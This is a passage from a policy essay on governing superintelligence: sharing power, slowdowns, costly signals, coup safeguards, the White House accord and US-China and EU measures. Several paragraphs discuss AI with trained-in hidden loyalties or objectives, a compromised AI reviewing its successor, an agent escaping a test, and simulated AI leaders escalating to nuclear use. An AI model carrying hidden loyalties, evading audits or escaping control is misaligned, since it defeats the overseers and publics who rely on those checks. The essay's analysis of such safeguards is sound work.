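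Some middle powers could demand control as well as benefits. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply things chip-makers need. Forethought thinks they could threaten to withhold equipment, close their markets to American AI or start an AI project together. It recommends that they form a coalition before negotiating with the United States. Many of these threats sound implausible today, but governments might take greater risks if they expected to lose all their power.

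This leverage may not last. An AI that could work out how ASML makes its machines would reduce the need for Dutch cooperation. Countries without a place in the supply chain have less to bargain with. They might do best by joining larger groups, using open-weight models where those are good enough, and demanding computing power on their own territory instead of access that others can switch off.

### Slowing down or stopping

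If no arrangement seems safe, the remaining choice is for nobody to hold superintelligence, at least for a while. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and others, 2024) proposes a 20-year ban on superintelligence. A halt would give researchers more time to learn how to control AI and governments more time to decide who should have it. If everyone obeyed, no country would lose its relative position.

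Rendall and colleagues see verification as a central difficulty, since a ban works only if states can detect cheating and will accept the monitoring this requires. Better algorithms would also make the ban harder to enforce each year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing needed to train a model of a given quality falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips to train today would need about 400 in five years. A ban on large training runs would probably slow this progress, because researchers learn from those runs, but inspectors would still have to look for ever smaller projects. Enforcing a long halt could eventually require some of the powers that worry critics of world government.

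In September 2026, some of the people leading AI development asked to slow it down. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to ANI (September 2026), OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Elon Musk, whose company develops Grok, also endorsed Amodei's view. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. According to a *New York Times* report that Rendall and colleagues cite, President Trump thought the only control AI needed was a smart president. Later that month, Trump and six technology companies signed a safety agreement, but the Associated Press (September 2026) described it as "self-policing".

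These calls strengthen the case for few holders, at least for a time, because three companies can agree to slow down more easily than fifty. They also raise the question of who gave those companies the right to decide. Ferguson describes similar doubts about Project Glasswing, which could become either a serious system of self-regulation or a cartel.

A slowdown by American companies alone would use up their lead. If they were seven months ahead and halved their pace while Chinese companies kept going, the lead would disappear in 14 months. It would last longer if the Chinese companies relied on copying American discoveries. With an 18-month lead, the Americans could go at half speed for three years before losing it, so Anthropic can consistently want both a longer lead and a slower pace. But a Chinese official would see restrictions on chips now and only a promise of restraint later. The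 American and Chinese governments agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Axios (September 2026). That could make a joint slowdown possible, but it does not commit either government to one.

A slowdown could keep open the question of who should hold superintelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress becomes explosive. Suppose sole power is worth 10 to a country, shared power 6 and no power 0. If two rivals each have an even chance of winning, racing is worth 5 to each, so both should prefer to share. A country that is more than 60% sure it will win should prefer to race.

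## How could the holders be bound?

An agreement to share power or slow down is worth little if the leader can break it once it is ahead. Other countries and the leader's own citizens therefore need restraints that keep working after the leader has become much stronger than they are.

### Promises to other states

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They argue that this would serve American interests, because a frightened rival might start a preventive war. Since promises alone are easy to make, Patell and Guest look at costly signals, which are sacrifices that either reveal a government's intentions or change what it would gain by attacking.

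Some sacrifices reassure a rival much better than others. Suppose conquest would be worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one, and a preventive war by the rival would leave either of them 10 worse off. A restrained government would sacrifice up to 10 to reassure its rival and avoid the war. An aggressive one would sacrifice up to 110, because it would avoid the war and conquer the rival later. An aggressive government would therefore make any sacrifice that a restrained one would, so the rival couldn't use the sacrifice to tell them apart. The table shows what an aggressive government gets if the rival doesn't attack first.

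| What the government commits itself to | If it conquers | If it refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 0 |
| Giving up 5 now, whatever it does later | 95 | −5 |
| Losing 60 if it conquers | 40 | 0 |
| Losing 120 if it conquers | −20 | 0 |

Only the last commitment makes an aggressive government hold back. It also means the rival doesn't have to guess what sort of government it faces.

The usual penalty for breaking a promise is a damaged reputation, but Patell and Guest doubt this would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, especially if the country gained from it, and foreign governments could do little to a country that dominated them. A penalty also has to deter the government after AI has changed what it can gain, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. If AI raised the value of conquest from 100 to 1,000, a penalty of 120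 would no longer matter much.

They also describe a type shift problem, in which leaders and their aims change. A rival might trust the current president completely and still worry about the next one. If each of the next five presidential elections had a 10% chance of choosing someone who would use the advantage for conquest, the chance of electing at least one such president would be 41%. Great power might also change the aims of a president who had meant to be restrained.

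Patell and Guest accept that no promise is likely to satisfy a rival that is sure both that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and that it wants to use it. But real rivals are less certain, so a little reassurance might be enough. In the earlier example of a preventive war, the rival attacked when it thought each of three claims about American AI was 60% likely. If reassurance lowered only its estimate that the United States would threaten its survival, to 50%, waiting would be worth 4.1 and fighting 4, so the rival would wait. The reassurance might also need to last only until the time when the rival expected to catch up.

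### Teaching AI to respect sovereignty

Patell and Guest propose, among other measures, that developers add a rule to the model specification, the document that sets out how a developer's AI should behave. The rule would require the AI to respect other countries' sovereignty, as the United States has already promised to do in the UN Charter. If American AI always obeyed the rule, the United States could not use it for conquest. Patell and Guest call a measure that removes the option of attack a foreclosure guarantee.

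China could read the published rule in a few minutes, but it would also have to find out whether the AI obeyed it. Developers can't ensure this, since users regularly get models to do things their developers tried to prevent. Fujimoto and Benz point out that researchers who study the inner workings of models do not yet have methods that would give conclusive evidence, or evidence all experts would accept. China would also have to know that the American military was using the published model, not an altered copy, and that it had no other model running in a secret data centre. If China thought each of these three conditions was 80% likely to hold, independently of the others, it would be only 51% confident in the whole arrangement. Inspections might raise that figure, but they could also show China how to build better AI.

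The United States could easily reverse the measure by retraining the model. To make this harder, the rule could also require the AI to help build only successors that obey the same rule. Patell and Guest consider this extremely difficult and dangerous, because developers need to be able to correct an AI's aims if they turn out to be wrong.

Even an AI that obeyed a rule against helping with aggression would have to decide what counted as aggression. The UN Charter allows self-defence, and the United States justified its 2025 air strikes on Iran partly as the defence of another country. A president could describe almost any attack on a rival as protecting an ally. The AI might also refuse to plan an invasion but help to design a cheaper engine, which the military could put in its missiles. A rule broad enough to prevent this would also block much useful research.

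The rule could still be useful as a warning. If the government could remove it only through a public process, as Patell and Guest suggest, other countries would know when it was removed. A government planning a surprise attack would probably prefer to alter a copy in secret, but the engineers and officials involved would have to keep quiet. The rule would therefore make conquest only slightly harder and reassure a rival only slightly.

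### Collateral and locks

Patell and Guest also consider stronger measures, although they think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them over the internet. If the United States attacked somebody, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. This is a form of escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the owner loses by breaking a promise. The arrangement could last indefinitely because the United States could keep using the chips.

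But the chips would have to be worth more than the conquest, and an aggressive country could build replacements at home before it attacked. It might also take the chips back by force, though the host could destroy them as soon as an attack on anyone began, so the attacker would have to surprise two countries at once.

Another possibility is to build weapons that can't be used to start a war. A weapon that fired only after an enemy attack would have to recognise an attack, and both sides would have reasons to fool its sensors. A weapon that switched itself off outside its own country would only have to detect its location, which is much simpler. But a missile that can't enter a rival's territory can't retaliate, so a location lock suits interceptors better than nuclear missiles. Rivals would also have to be sure that the owner had few unlocked weapons and couldn't remove the locks.

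A penalty could also be automatic. Patell and Guest mention the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned. But the countries that enforced them were much stronger than Iran. If the United States had a decisive advantage, no one else would be strong enough to enforce a penalty against it, so the penalty would have to take effect without them, for instance by cutting off power to American military data centres. A false alarm, or an enemy who faked evidence of an American attack, could then disarm the country.

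### Who can stop an attack?

Ordinary laws might restrain a president more reliably than new mechanisms would, because people in his own country would enforce them. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents often use force without asking. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, they must report to Congress within 48 hours and normally stop within 60 days unless Congress approves. The Obama administration argued in 2011 that its air strikes in Libya did not count as "hostilities", so the 60-day limit did not apply.

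AI could make such exceptions easier to use. Patell and Guest discuss a 2014 bill that would have required presidents to consult Congress about combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by autonomous weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Patell and Guest suggest a new law should require consultation before any use of force against a foreign state.

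Secrecy weakens this check further. In extraordinary circumstances, a president can limit notice of a covert action to eight congressional leaders. He can also inform Congress afterwards "in a timely fashion", which the law does not define. The defence secretary can restrict information about the most secret weapons programmes to a handful of members and staff. Patell and Guest suggest removing the secretary's power to do this for weapons developed with AI. They warn that this might make rivals think such weapons were close, but they expect the benefits to outweigh that risk.

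If the president is the offender, Congress can refuse him funding or remove him from office, but both take time and enough votes. These checks may be adequate in a war lasting months, but they would be nearly useless against a first strike that left the victim unable to resist by the time Congress met.

### Safeguards against a coup

A group that used AI to seize its own country could ignore Congress. Forethought proposes safeguards for AI companies and governments to put in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup. Many of these safeguards depend on people who might be the plotters.

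| Safeguard | Who would mainly enforce it | Who could act if the enforcer were the offender |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on use that bind senior officials and executives | The developer, through training and contracts | The government against an executive; courts, legislators and suppliers against a president |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | The developer and the auditors it admits | Regulators, staff who report wrongdoing, and rival companies |
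| Access to AI shared among institutions | The developer and the government | Legislators, auditors and opposition parties that already have access |
| Several suppliers for critical systems | The defence ministry | Legislators, through laws and budgets, and the other suppliers |

The rules would require AI to obey the law and to refuse to help anybody bypass a company's security. They would also prevent any one person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officers or need the approval of several senior officials, perhaps with a judge able to veto them. Forethought acknowledges that inserting a hidden loyalty might not be illegal in itself, so the rules would have to forbid it separately. A company can adopt or drop such rules quickly, whereas a law is harder to pass and to repeal.

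In 2025, Forethought argued that contracts would be a fairly durable safeguard because a government can't change a supplier's terms by itself. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested this argument a year later, when the government didn't change Anthropic's terms but turned to other suppliers. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot. A restriction in one company's contract protects the public only if other companies insist on it too, or if legislators make it law.

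Auditors need to do more than question the model. Forethought cites an exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) in which teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Teams that could examine the training data found it, while a team that could only question the model did not. Forethought therefore wants auditors to see the data and, ideally, the code and its history. It also recommends that companies give separate teams control of different stages of training, have several people review all code, and store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places. The fingerprint would reveal later tampering, but not a loyalty inserted before the model was finished.

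These precautions have to bind the chief executive, who can normally demand access to anything or dismiss those who object. They would also weaken if AI replaced the company's staff, since a compromised AI might review its own successor. Forethought wants people to stay in control of separate stages even when AI could do all the work. This would slow the company down, so a chief executive could plausibly present removing those people as a way to keep up with competitors.

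Sharing access to the leading AI would let other people check what it was doing and use it to defend themselves. Forethought proposes making AI help with political strategy widely available, including to all parties. It would also give the best hacking tools first to people protecting important systems, and have several government bodies oversee AI that designs weapons. In all three cases, it strongly opposes giving access to only one actor. A head of state could try to shut others out by classifying the AI as secret. Sharing is therefore safest if it begins early, when people would notice losing access and still be strong enough to object.

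Buying military AI from several companies makes it less likely that all of an army's systems are compromised, but more likely that some are. If each supplier's systems have an independent 5% chance of containing a hidden loyalty, the chance that all the army's systems do is 5% with one supplier and 0.25% with two. But with ten suppliers, the chance that at least one supplier's systems are compromised rises to 40%, and Davidson thinks a tenth of an army's AI could be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing. The uncompromised systems therefore have to be able to detect an illegal attack and resist it. The suppliers must also be independent. Forethought warns that several contractors could all build their products with the same company's AI and so end up with the same hidden loyalty.

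Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards before seizing power. It replies that many potential plotters are probably opportunists, who would act only if an easy chance appeared. Powerful people who don't know which of them will be able to seize control also have a reason to restrain each other in advance. This is persuasive about a chief executive who might be tempted by a tool he already has, but less so about a president who already wants to stay in power and whose party controls the legislature. The safeguards would mainly delay such a president and reveal his intentions while officers and judges could still refuse to cooperate.

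### The White House accord and American state laws

Few of these safeguards were in force by December 2026. The main American measure was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary.

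The accord asks each company for four layers of control. The company monitors its models, especially for dangers involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method.

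Most of this work was not yet due when officials met the companies on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and each will aim to have its board committee meet by then.

The accord mostly covers AI that disobeys the company and barely covers people who misuse obedient AI. In the text published in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies promise controls to ensure that their technology "behaves as intended" and does not hack other systems "in unintended ways". A cyberattack ordered by the president would be intended. A chief executive who deliberately trained a loyalty into a model would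 also consider that loyalty intended. A good auditor might still find it, but the accord does not specifically call for auditors to look for it.

The companies also choose their own auditors. In September, Dario Amodei proposed having independent evaluators work inside the companies. ANI reported that month that Anthropic had committed to this and that Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators might learn more than auditors who visit occasionally, and they could warn the public about a dangerous model or an executive trying to avoid the rules. They would have much less power over what a government did with a model after delivery, particularly on a classified network.

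Nobody can sue a company merely for breaking a voluntary promise to the White House. But *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Arnold & Porter, observes that such commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law. Such a law could make the controls on companies enforceable, but it would still not restrain the president.

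Some states have gone further in regulating developers. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, which could help expose a plot inside a company. Legislators dropped a proposed requirement for independent audits before passing the law, but developers must still describe how they use outside assessors. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, places similar duties on large developers.

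California's law excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. Even without that exclusion, a state would find it hard to control how the national armed forces use AI. The federal government may also weaken states' power to regulate companies, since Trump ordered his lawyers in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that he considered too burdensome.

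### Talks between the United States and China

In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue's aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways to test advanced models, keep human judgment in control and warn each other of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

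Fujimoto and Benz call measures of this kind confidence-building measures, which reduce the risk of war through openness and cooperation without limiting what either side may build. They may suit AI better than a traditional treaty, because private companies develop the technology and it could change substantially during long negotiations. An incident channel might, for example, let the United States explain that an AI agent attacking Chinese computers had escaped from a company's test, though China would have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

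Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives two accounts of the conversation. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more generally that Xi wanted the countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Bessent's version would be a significant commitment if both governments accepted it, but they would still have to define "major military actions" and find a way to check compliance.

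Human control would make some accidental wars less likely. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations in which language models playing national leaders sometimes escalated suddenly, and a few used nuclear weapons. But human control would do little to prevent aggression, because the person in control might be the aggressor, such as a president who personally approves every target in an invasion. Neither account describes anything that would stop a government from using AI to take over its own country.

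Older limits on force are also weakening. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Inspectors could count the missiles it covered, so its expiry suggests that verification alone doesn't preserve an agreement that governments no longer want.

### European and international law

The European Union's AI Act is much more binding than the White House accord. It requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the EU can fine those that don't. But it does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company operates them. The Act therefore restrains companies that sell AI in Europe far more than European governments that might use it in an attack.

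Despite the exclusion, the Act applies when police use a military system for ordinary law enforcement. For instance, it restricts live facial recognition in public places, which could make it harder for a government to track its opponents. But a government could try to avoid these rules by claiming that its opponents threatened national security, and national courts would have to be independent enough to reject the claim.

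Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade. They asked the current group of experts, which works under a treaty on conventional weapons, to draft elements of a possible agreement for a conference in November 2026. Its drafts would ban autonomous weapons that can't comply with the laws of war and require human judgment and control over other autonomous weapons. The group decides by consensus, so one military power can block an agreement that nearly everyone else wants. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia voting against. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force by December 2026.

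Such a treaty would govern how countries fight rather than whether they may start a war, so an invader whose drones avoided civilians could comply with it. The existing conventional weapons treaty also excludes riots and other disturbances short of armed conflict, so an agreement under it might not stop a president from sending armed robots against a protest.

The UN Charter already prohibits countries from using force to conquer others, with or without AI. The Security Council is responsible for enforcing this ban, but the United States and China, the two countries most likely to gain a decisive lead, can each veto any action against themselves.
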